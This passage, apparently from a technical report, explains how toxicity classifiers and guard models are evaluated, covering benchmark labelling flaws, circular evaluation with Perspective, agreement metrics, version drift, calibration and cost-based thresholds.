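A classifier can also fail because the benchmark covers harms its developer never meant it to detect. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrail systems on texts about eight fields, including finance, law, code and cybersecurity. OpenAI's older text moderation service had an F1 of zero in finance and law. Its newer moderation service scored 0.59 in cybersecurity but 0.003 in code generation. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero in finance and about 0.2 on social media.

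A service that scores zero in a benchmark's finance category may still be good at finding hate speech, because it isn't designed to detect requests for help with insider trading. Researchers can't easily correct for such differences by comparing systems one category at a time. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, warns that these comparisons are unreliable because datasets and guards define their categories in incompatible ways. Reducing all categories to "safe" and "unsafe" makes a comparison possible, but every unsafe text of a kind the classifier isn't designed to detect then counts as a miss.

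### Fourteen checkers on 79,331 prompts

Harsh and colleagues tested fourteen checkers, and several of these causes affected the results. Overall recall ranged from 84% for Qwen3Guard to 16% for MetaHateBERT, an encoder classifier for hate speech. The checkers' ranking changed a lot from one category to the next.

| Checker | Profanity caught | Harassment caught | Violence caught | All unsafe prompts caught |
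|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 76% | 78% | 98% | 84% |
| EthicalEye | 92% | 90% | 19% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12% | 19% | 81% | 33% |
| MetaHateBERT | 21% | 29% | 4% | 16% |

EthicalEye, an encoder classifier for toxicity with 270 million parameters, had the highest recall on profanity and harassment of the fourteen models tested, including guard models many times its size. Yet it caught only 19% of the prompts about violence. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Which model is more suitable therefore depends on whether a developer wants to stop insults or requests for violent acts.

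The labels also make these results harder to interpret, because most are based on scores from Perspective, itself a toxicity classifier. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain only harmful requests, supplied 257 prompts, all labelled unsafe. BeaverTails supplied another 11,553 unsafe prompts, labelled by humans. The remaining 67,521, or 85% of the total, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of web passages with Perspective scores. Harsh and colleagues labelled a prompt from this collection unsafe if any of its seven scores was above 0.5. All 35,938 harmless prompts in the benchmark and most of the profanity prompts got their labels this way, so EthicalEye's lead on profanity largely reflects its agreement with Perspective.

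The cut-off of 0.5 has a large effect on the results. It decides which prompts count as unsafe, and is separate from any threshold inside the checkers. Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs, with these results for Qwen3Guard:

| Cut-off for the labels | Prompts that count as unsafe | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 71% | 97% | 0.819 |
| 0.4 | 79% | 76% | 90% | 0.822 |
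| 0.5 | 55% | 84% | 69% | 0.756 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 90% | 43% | 0.582 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 92% | 34% | 0.494 |

Qwen3Guard's answers are the same in every row, so the change in labels alone lowers its precision from 97% to 34%. The effect is so large because more than half of the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, about 37,500, have scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Harsh and colleagues defend a threshold of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there. Their own results contradict this, since only three of the fourteen checkers peak at 0.5, and Qwen3Guard's F1 is higher at 0.4 than at 0.5. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would show where the labels best match the checkers' answers without showing that the labels are right.

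Some labels may also depend on words that the checkers were not given. The paper's appendix defines each score as an average over the prompt and its continuation, but the checkers judged only prompts.

Qwen3Guard's first place in recall also depends on counting its "controversial" answers as unsafe. Counting them as safe would have put the model tenth. Nvidia's Nemotron narrowly leads on F1.

### From website comments to chatbot text

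For a guardrail, the most important change of source is from website comments to chatbot conversations. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this change, using 10,166 messages that real users had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot. Of these messages, 7.1% were toxic. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic, with a precision of 91% for Perspective and 84% for OpenAI's service.

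Chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, unlike people who comment on news articles, and a toxic request can be polite. Some of the messages were jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, and Perspective caught 1.2% of them.

Lin and colleagues then trained the same RoBERTa network on different datasets and tested each version on the chatbot messages. Changing only the training data, from Jigsaw's comments to other ToxicChat messages, raised the F1 from 0.28 to 0.72. Some of the gain again comes from fitting a particular set of annotators, since the same four researchers labelled both the training and the test messages.

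The researchers also used Perspective to build this benchmark. To save work in the first round, they assumed that any message with a Perspective score below about 0.04 was harmless and left it out of the evaluation. In a trial, one of 48 toxic messages scored below that threshold. This shortcut could only have made Perspective look better, because Perspective would have missed any toxic messages that were left out. However, the figures describe the services as they were in 2023.

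*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on what chatbots write, rather than on what users write, as ToxicChat does. It contains 7,838 outputs about 34 identity groups from six language models, and some of the outputs were produced after a jailbreak. The researchers labelled every output themselves as hate or not, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. They then ran eight detectors on the outputs, including the Detoxify version of unbiased-toxic-roberta, the classifier that LLM Guard uses.

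That classifier did worst of the eight. It caught 76% of the hateful outputs with a precision of 69%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless ones. Perspective caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 22%. These harmless outputs are hard to classify because they all discuss an identity group. A typical chatbot's replies would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Perspective's F1 was higher on outputs from GPT-3.5 (0.88) than on comparable posts by people (0.68), but it was only 0.62 on outputs from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues trace much of the drop on GPT-4 to swearing. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless outputs, for instance as emphasis in praise of a group, and in 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless outputs, compared with 19% of GPT-3.5's. So a detector's results can change when a developer swaps the language model behind a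 chatbot, even if the detector stays the same. None of the six models is current, and the figures for today's models could be better or worse.

### Circular evaluation

Evaluation becomes circular when the labels in a test come from the classifier under test or a closely related one. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues describe how this happened with Perspective. Researchers used its scores to label datasets such as RealToxicityPrompts, trained new models on such labels, and then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Of the papers they reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

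Suppose a benchmark uses Perspective to label 1,000 politely bigoted texts, and Perspective misses three quarters of them, as it did in ToxiGen. The benchmark then lists those 750 texts as harmless. A guard model that correctly flags all 1,000 gets 750 false positives and a precision of 25%. A copy of Perspective gets a perfect score because it makes the same mistakes as the labels.

This problem could affect the benchmark of 79,331 prompts. Nearly all the checkers had a lower F1 on RealToxicityPrompts than on the other three sources. Harsh and colleagues attribute the low recall there to the subtlety of naturally occurring toxicity. Errors in Perspective's labels would also lower F1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The other sources contain no harmless texts, so precision on them is always 100%, which raises their F1. Telling these explanations apart would require human labels for a sample of the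 prompts.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which presents a method for making language models less toxic, still counts an output as toxic if Perspective scores it above 50%. If the method taught a model to replace insults with politely worded prejudice, the model would probably score as less toxic.

Once Perspective closes, researchers will no longer be able to grade new texts with it, but the old labels will remain in use, including those that a later version would have changed. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They recommend using the archive only for comparison with past work, and using human labels for new tests where possible.

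### Whether rankings are more stable than scores

A developer choosing between classifiers may not mind if their scores change, as long as their ranking stays the same. There is some evidence that rankings are stable. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7. In the audit of five services, Perspective ranked second by AUC on three of four datasets and third on the other, which is steadier than one would expect from its miss rates.

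The ranking was much less consistent across benchmarks when measured by accuracy, which depends on the threshold. Perspective came second on Civil Comments and HateXplain, fourth on ToxiGen and last on SBIC. The ranking of the fourteen checkers was also stable mainly at the top. PoliteGuard, an encoder classifier for impolite text, ranked fourth by recall when the cutoff for the labels was 0.3 and tenth when it was 0.7.

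Harsh and colleagues report that their rankings also hold across the four sources, but their figures include large exceptions. Qwen3Guard, first overall, came eleventh on StrongREJECT. EthicalEye had the third-highest F1 on RealToxicityPrompts but caught only 7% of HarmBench. Rankings seem to change less when the same labels are made stricter or looser than when the kind of harm changes.

Rankings can also depend on accidents in how a benchmark was built. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines benchmarks for models that read both images and text. In one, the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, so the source of an image was enough to predict its label. The ranking of the fourteen models tested changed once the researchers controlled for such shortcuts.

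Testing on many datasets and reporting each result separately reveals these reversals. GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez released in 2024, does this with 40 datasets and 13 models. Harsh and colleagues object that it leaves the results fragmented, without a common set of categories. But a developer who knows what kind of text a guardrail will check may find separate results more useful than an average that includes irrelevant kinds of text.

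Even when the ranking is stable, the best classifier may not be good enough to use. OpenAI's service had the highest accuracy of the five on HateXplain, but it wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts.

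## How far classifiers agree with each other and with their own later versions

Developers often have no human labels for their own texts, so they check one classifier against another. For a guardrail, agreement on which texts to flag matters more than agreement on how to rank them, and two classifiers may rank texts in the same order but flag different ones.

### Same ranking, different flags

In this invented example, two classifiers score the same ten chatbot replies.

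| Reply | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flagged at 0.5 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Both |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Both |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | Both |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A only |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | A only |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A only |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Neither |

Classifiers A and B rank the ten replies in the same order, so their Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 1. But A flags six replies and B flags three, so they make the same decision on only seven.

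Some of those seven matches could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If A flagged 60% of replies and B flagged 30%, both at random, they would both flag 18% and both pass 28%, so they would agree on 46% by chance. Their observed agreement is 70%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.44.

Lowering B's threshold to 0.25 removes the disagreement, because B then flags the same six replies as A. A difference in ranking is harder to fix. If B scored reply 9 above reply 2, no threshold would make B flag reply 2 and pass reply 9, as A does.

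Kappa's correction for chance matters most when flags are rare. Suppose two classifiers each flag two of 100 replies, but never the same one. They make the same decision on 96 replies, yet kappa is −0.02 because they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

### Evidence from chatbot text

Detoxify and Perspective rank some model outputs very similarly. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make two small language models less toxic and scored the results with Detoxify. To check that their findings didn't depend on the choice of classifier, they rescored one set of outputs from Google's Gemma-2-2B with Perspective. The Spearman (rank) and Pearson (linear) correlations between the two classifiers' scores were both 0.91.

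The check covered continuations of at most 20 tokens from one modified version of one model, and Goyal and colleagues didn't report how often the two classifiers made the same decision. Even with a correlation of 0.91 between their scores, the classifiers could disagree on many texts. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, and each classifier flagged its highest-scoring tenth of texts, each would pass about 30% of the texts the other flagged. This figure is only a rough guide because real toxicity scores aren't normally distributed.

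*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of four classifiers on the outputs of five language models. Perspective and a RoBERTa classifier for implicit hate had a kappa of 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts and only 0.08 on ToxiGen. Most pairs of classifiers scored below 0.20, but two of the four don't measure toxicity. One checks whether a chatbot refused a harmful request, and the other checks whether it carried the request out. Kappa also depends on a small number of texts, because flags were rare. In the standard test, Perspective gave a score of 0.5 or more to at most 6% of any model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts.

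Larger differences appear in real conversations. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. It counted toxic messages in two separate ways, first as those Detoxify scored above 0.1 and then as those OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged.

| Messages | Flagged by Detoxify | Flagged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages | 4.1% | 2.9% |
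| All chatbot replies | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude's replies | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok's replies | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Detoxify flagged more of the user messages than OpenAI's endpoint did, but only half as many of the chatbot replies. Changing Detoxify's threshold could not close both gaps, because it would move both of its rates in the same direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two detectors respond differently to the way users and chatbots write. They may also be detecting different things, since OpenAI's categories include violence and self-harm. Detoxify also supports only some of the languages in the collection.

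Which chatbot has the highest rate of toxic replies depends on the detector. Detoxify flags Claude's replies most often, while OpenAI's detector flags Grok's most often. The Claude figure comes from only 946 conversations. Grok has the largest share of conversations with a toxic reply under both detectors, so Claude's high rate under Detoxify probably comes from a few conversations with many flagged replies.

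### Seven systems on the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built sentences from interchangeable parts because real conversations differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why two classifiers disagree. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases. Most then ended with one of 70 phrases that encouraged hostility or harm. Combining the parts in every possible way produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and the researchers added about 380,000 positive and neutral ones. The groups ranged from races and religions to animal rights activists, and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names.

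The researchers sent the sentences to seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. Perspective may have scored lowest partly because the researchers treated its toxicity score as a hate speech score.

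The gaps between systems also depended on the group in the sentence. These are average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

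OpenAI's endpoint gave sentences about Christians much higher scores than Perspective did, but gave sentences about "woke people" lower scores, so neither system is consistently stricter. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. It was lowest, at about 0.1, for sentences with certain slurs. Among the categories, scores varied least for sexual orientation and most for education and interest groups.

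The systems also use different thresholds to turn scores into decisions. Fasching and Lelkes compared each system's scores with its yes-or-no answers and found that Mistral's endpoint flags a sentence above 0.629, while OpenAI's appears to do so at about 0.40. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's would flag it. Perspective gives no yes-or-no answer. For the general language models, the threshold depended on the group. Mistral Large began to answer "yes" at a score of around 0.4 for sentences about Christians, but above 0.6 for sentences with slurs against Black people. A developer who asks such a model for a score and sets one threshold may therefore get different decisions from one who asks it for a yes-or-no answer.

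Some of the disagreement comes from classifiers ranking the same sentences differently, which new thresholds can't fix. Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's endpoint gave the same positive sentences an average of 0.03 and scored the hateful ones much higher. A threshold on Mistral's scores that let most of the positive sentences through would also let through most of the hateful ones.

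The experiment has no human ratings, so it measures inconsistency but can't show which system is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the results with people's judgements. The sentences also lack the irony and coded language of real hate speech. Every group appears equally often, so rarely attacked groups count as much as frequent targets. All four general models have since had successors, so the individual scores are out of date.

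### When the same classifier changes

Perspective's score for the same text could change from one year to the next because Jigsaw retrained the model. Some retraining was necessary, since slurs and coded language change. But Jigsaw didn't give users a version number and said it could not announce every update, so users couldn't tell which version had produced a score.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, though their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

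The drop was largest among the highest scores. The dataset originally contained 25,000 texts from each quarter of the scale, but after rescoring only about 5,200 were left in the top quarter. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.75 would therefore have become much more lenient.

A general fall in a classifier's scores does little harm to comparisons if a researcher scores every text on the same day, but it can distort a table that combines old and new scores. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models, scored each model's outputs when the model joined and then kept the result. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed places in the ranking, since a model can move when its neighbours' scores change. The ranking puts the least toxic model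 first. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%. No other model moved more than five places.

Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. For UDDIA, a method published only a few months earlier, a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. The UDDIA paper had compared the method with older ones using their published scores, which can credit a new method with an improvement that came from Perspective's retraining. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods, even though its own toxicity score had fallen.

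### After Perspective closes

Once Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, this kind of rescoring will be impossible. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

Perspective's closure also affects research beyond guardrails. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers and 50 used it to study online discussion.

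Hartmann and colleagues collected the archive's 5.9 million scores between May 22 and August 28, 2026, and saved the time of each query because there was no version number. They published the scores and record identifiers without the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive also can't show what Perspective would have returned in 2020.

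A developer replacing Perspective with Detoxify would be mistaken to keep the same threshold, such as 0.7, because the same number can flag a different share of texts. The developer could run Detoxify on archived texts that resemble the application's own and find the threshold that flags as many of them as Perspective did. Any remaining disagreements would arise because the two classifiers rank texts differently, and people could read a sample of them to see which classifier was right. Choosing a replacement only by how closely it matched Perspective would favour a classifier that had copied Perspective's errors, much like the circular evaluations in the previous section.

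### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Goyal and colleagues took the correlation of 0.91 as evidence that their results reflected real toxicity rather than a quirk of Detoxify. That inference is sound only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

When two classifiers make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each classifies 80% of the texts in a collection correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the texts and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and 94% of their shared verdicts are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every text, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are correct.

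Detoxify and Perspective are probably closer to the second pair than to the first, because both learned from labels Jigsaw collected. If those labels mark polite bigotry as harmless, both classifiers will tend to miss it. Gugg and colleagues likewise suspect that shared training data or similar designs explain the higher kappas in their study.

A classifier's agreement with human raters can also mislead if it has learned from their labels. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran two models from the Detoxify library on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Crowd raters had called 7.6% of the comments toxic. At a threshold of 0.6, one model flagged 3.8% and had a kappa of 0.44 with the raters' majority. At the same threshold, the "unbiased" model flagged nearly twice as many comments (7.0%) and had a kappa of 0.71, but it had learned partly from the Civil Comments labels.

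Classifiers can label comments differently and still share a bias. Yue and Vance also tested seven language models from six developers and found that all of them tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. When each model was set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, harmless comments with four or more second-person words were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless comments lowered the flag rates of the two Claude models, which suggests that the word itself was part of the cause. When several of these models flag the same comment, they may therefore all be making the same mistake. Claude Haiku, the model they tested most widely, did not have this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so the bias may matter less for guardrails than for forum moderation.

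High agreement can also hide an error that affects one kind of text. Yue and Vance asked whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread. By the raters' labels, toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies. Claude Haiku's labels showed a rise of 0.93 points per level, because deeper replies contain "you" more often. The researchers proved that even a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 against the raters could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65, because kappa reflects errors across the whole collection, regardless of which comments they affect.

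Disagreement between classifiers is more informative than agreement because when two classifiers give opposite verdicts on a text under the same policy, at least one must be wrong. Those texts are a good place for human reviewers to start, but reviewers also need to see some of the texts on which the classifiers agree to find the errors they share.

### Pinned versions, control texts and rescoring

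Pinning a version means recording which model produced a score and continuing to use that model. A developer can pin an open classifier such as Detoxify by saving the weights and the software that runs them. The software matters because Unitary warns that its Hugging Face copies give different results from the Detoxify library. With a hosted service, pinning depends on the provider. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" without changing the name.

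A language model's labels may change even without a new version. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku label about 60,000 comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of its decisions changed. Pinning a classifier to one version also keeps it from learning new slurs.

Rescoring a fixed set of texts can reveal a change that the provider didn't announce. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark rescore such a set whenever a new model joins, and rescore all the earlier models if the results have changed. A developer can do the same for a guardrail by saving a few hundred replies and scoring them every week. If an update changed 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision. Adding replies with scores near the threshold would make the test more sensitive, because a small change in score can reverse those decisions.

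Rescoring old texts with the classifier's current version makes results from different years comparable. This requires the texts, so Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' outputs with the scores and the date of scoring. They also advise treating any score published without its text as out of date.

These measures can keep a classifier's results consistent or reveal that they have changed, but they can't show which version is more accurate. That requires human labels, though a modest number may be enough. Yue and Vance's method uses a classifier's scores to choose which comments people should label, then corrects the classifier's estimate with those labels. In simulations, a thousand labels were enough to reject the apparent rise in toxicity when Claude Haiku classified 1.25 million comments.

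## What a score means and where to set the threshold

Most classifiers' scores differ, often widely, from the actual probability that a text is toxic, so a developer who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance may block far more harmless text than expected. Google encouraged this reading in its guidance for developers, which described Perspective's scores as capturing "the probability of whether a comment is toxic".

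### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, people should judge about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 to be toxic. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score of a calibrated classifier would leave the order of the texts, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the scores would no longer match the frequencies.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts texts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of toxic texts there. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

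ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share toxic in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total.

A low ECE can hide large errors in the high scores when toxic text is rare. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 chatbot replies, and a researcher groups them into two bins by score. The 9,800 replies in the lower bin have an average score of 0.02, and 1% of them are toxic. The other 200 have an average score of 0.80, but only 30% are toxic. The ECE is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 2%, even though the scores that trigger the guardrail are on average 50 percentage points too high.

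Studies of checkers that give a yes-or-no verdict often use a variant of ECE that compares the model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. Under this variant, a toxicity score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "harmless".

### Overconfident networks

Neural networks tend to return scores that are too extreme. Once a network classifies its training texts correctly, it can lower its loss further by pushing the raw number z away from 0, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.99. The network makes more mistakes on new texts than on its training texts, so such extreme scores are not justified there.

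In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. They rescaled the probabilities that each model gave its two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to 1. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard each had most of their confidence values between 90% and 100%.

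A classifier's confidence scores can be poorly calibrated even when its verdicts are accurate. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the language model that wrote the replies. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar.

General-purpose language models are also overconfident when used as moderators. *Safety-Flag* tested six of them on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half harmless. Their confidence averaged 94% and their accuracy 74%.

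Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides z by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled texts the model hasn't trained on. *Safety-Flag* fitted one temperature per model on half of its texts and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At Mistral-7B's temperature of 5.7, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.69.

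Temperature scaling changed none of the verdicts, because dividing z by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, and it kept the ranking of the texts the same. It therefore can't make a poor moderator accurate. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts before scaling and would still do so afterward. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that *Safety-Flag* ranks, yet it missed 54% of harmful texts. At a threshold other than 0.5, scaling changes decisions unless the developer also converts the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a guardrail would block the Mistral-7B text at its raw score of 0.99 but pass it at its scaled score of 0.69.

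Developers without labelled texts can try contextual calibration, which measures a guard model's bias toward one verdict on an input with no content and corrects for it. Liu and colleagues found this very effective for prompts, while temperature scaling helped more with replies.

### Correcting for the base rate

A calibrated score is valid only for a particular mix of toxic and harmless text. The temperatures in *Safety-Flag* suit an even split, since half of its texts are harmful. Jigsaw also normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, but few real comment sections are half toxic.

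In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) thought this step was mainly meant to keep 0.8 a useful threshold when Jigsaw updated the model. That would help a site that had already chosen its threshold, but it wouldn't turn the scores into probabilities for that site.

The correction for a different base rate uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. By Bayes' theorem, if p is a score calibrated at an even split and π is the real base rate, then

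corrected odds = p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π)

With a base rate of 1%, the corrected odds for a score of 0.7 are 2.33 × 0.01/0.99, or 0.0236. That is a probability of 2.3%, so about two in a hundred replies with this score would be toxic.

| Score calibrated at an even split | Probability if 10% are toxic | If 1% are toxic | If 0.1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
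| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 where it was. The base rate shifts z by a constant, so the two repairs combine into

corrected z = z/T + ln(π / (1 − π))

Temperature scaling lowers the score of the Mistral-7B text from a raw 0.99 to 0.69, and correcting for a 1% base rate then lowers it to 0.022.

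The formula assumes that only the proportion of toxic texts has changed, and that toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in the old setting. A move from website comments to chatbot replies violates that assumption. Measuring the relationship between score and probability directly is safer. Vidgen and colleagues did this for Perspective, using tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 election. They drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of scores, 1,000 in all, and had five people label each one. They then fitted a curve that converts a score into the probability that most annotators would call the tweet toxic.

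A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. Recalibration cut the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and label, from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets not used for fitting. The five annotators' counts of toxic tweets ranged from 12 to 103 out of 1,000, but Perspective's scores were substantially too high by all of their standards.

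A classifier trained on shares of votes estimates the share of raters who would object to a text, not the chance that the text would be labelled toxic. Perspective was trained on such shares, according to a copy of its documentation on the site Modsys. If ten raters each had an independent 70% chance of objecting to a text, more than half of them would object 85% of the time. A score of 0.7 would then be correct as the expected share of objecting raters but too low as the chance that a majority would object.

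### How rare toxicity lowers precision

Precision falls as toxic texts become rarer, as in the earlier example of Perspective on Civil Comments. The general formula is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 95%, when half of all texts are toxic. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, its precision falls to 15%. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 toxic ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% with no loss of recall.

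Developers seldom know their base rate, and published flag rates are a poor substitute. In SHARECHAT, the collection of shared chatbot conversations, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 3.2% of chatbot replies. Yan and colleagues compare this with 5.18% in WildChat and 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two other collections of conversations. These figures include false alarms and leave out misses:

share flagged = recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

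If the endpoint had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag rate of 3.2% would imply that 2.8% of replies were toxic. With a false positive rate of 3%, it would imply only 0.3%. A difference of two percentage points in the false positive rate changes the estimated share of toxic replies by a factor of about ten. To find out which estimate is closer, people have to label a sample of replies, including some that the classifier passed.

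### A threshold from the cost of each error

Once a score is a real probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless text and C_FN the cost of missing a toxic one. For a text with probability p of being toxic, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and passing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

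p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a developer doesn't have to put a price on either error.

When a chatbot tutors children, an abusive reply could upset a child and lose the company a school's business, while a false alarm means a short apology and a second attempt. If the company judges a miss to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any reply with at least a 1/51 (about 2%) probability of being abusive. In a tool for adult novelists, blocking a villain's speech spoils the work the customer is paying for, and a missed abusive line bothers few customers. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

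These thresholds apply to corrected probabilities, so the developer has to convert them into raw scores. Suppose both products use a classifier calibrated on an even split of toxic and non-toxic text, and that 0.1% of the tutor's replies and 5% of the fiction tool's replies are toxic under their own policies. Running the base-rate correction backward gives a raw threshold of 0.95 for the tutor and 0.99 for the fiction tool. The tutor's threshold is high because toxic replies are rare, even though the company would accept up to 50 false alarms to prevent one miss. A raw threshold of 0.5 would make sense for the tutor only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

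How bad a false alarm is relative to a miss is a judgement, and two sensible people could differ on it by a factor of ten. It also depends on what the guardrail does when it flags text. A false alarm does little harm if the guardrail silently generates a new reply, which justifies a lower threshold, but it does a lot of harm if the guardrail suspends the user's account.

The same reasoning can help a developer choose between classifiers. *Safety-Flag* measures the cost per text in units of one false alarm:

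cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

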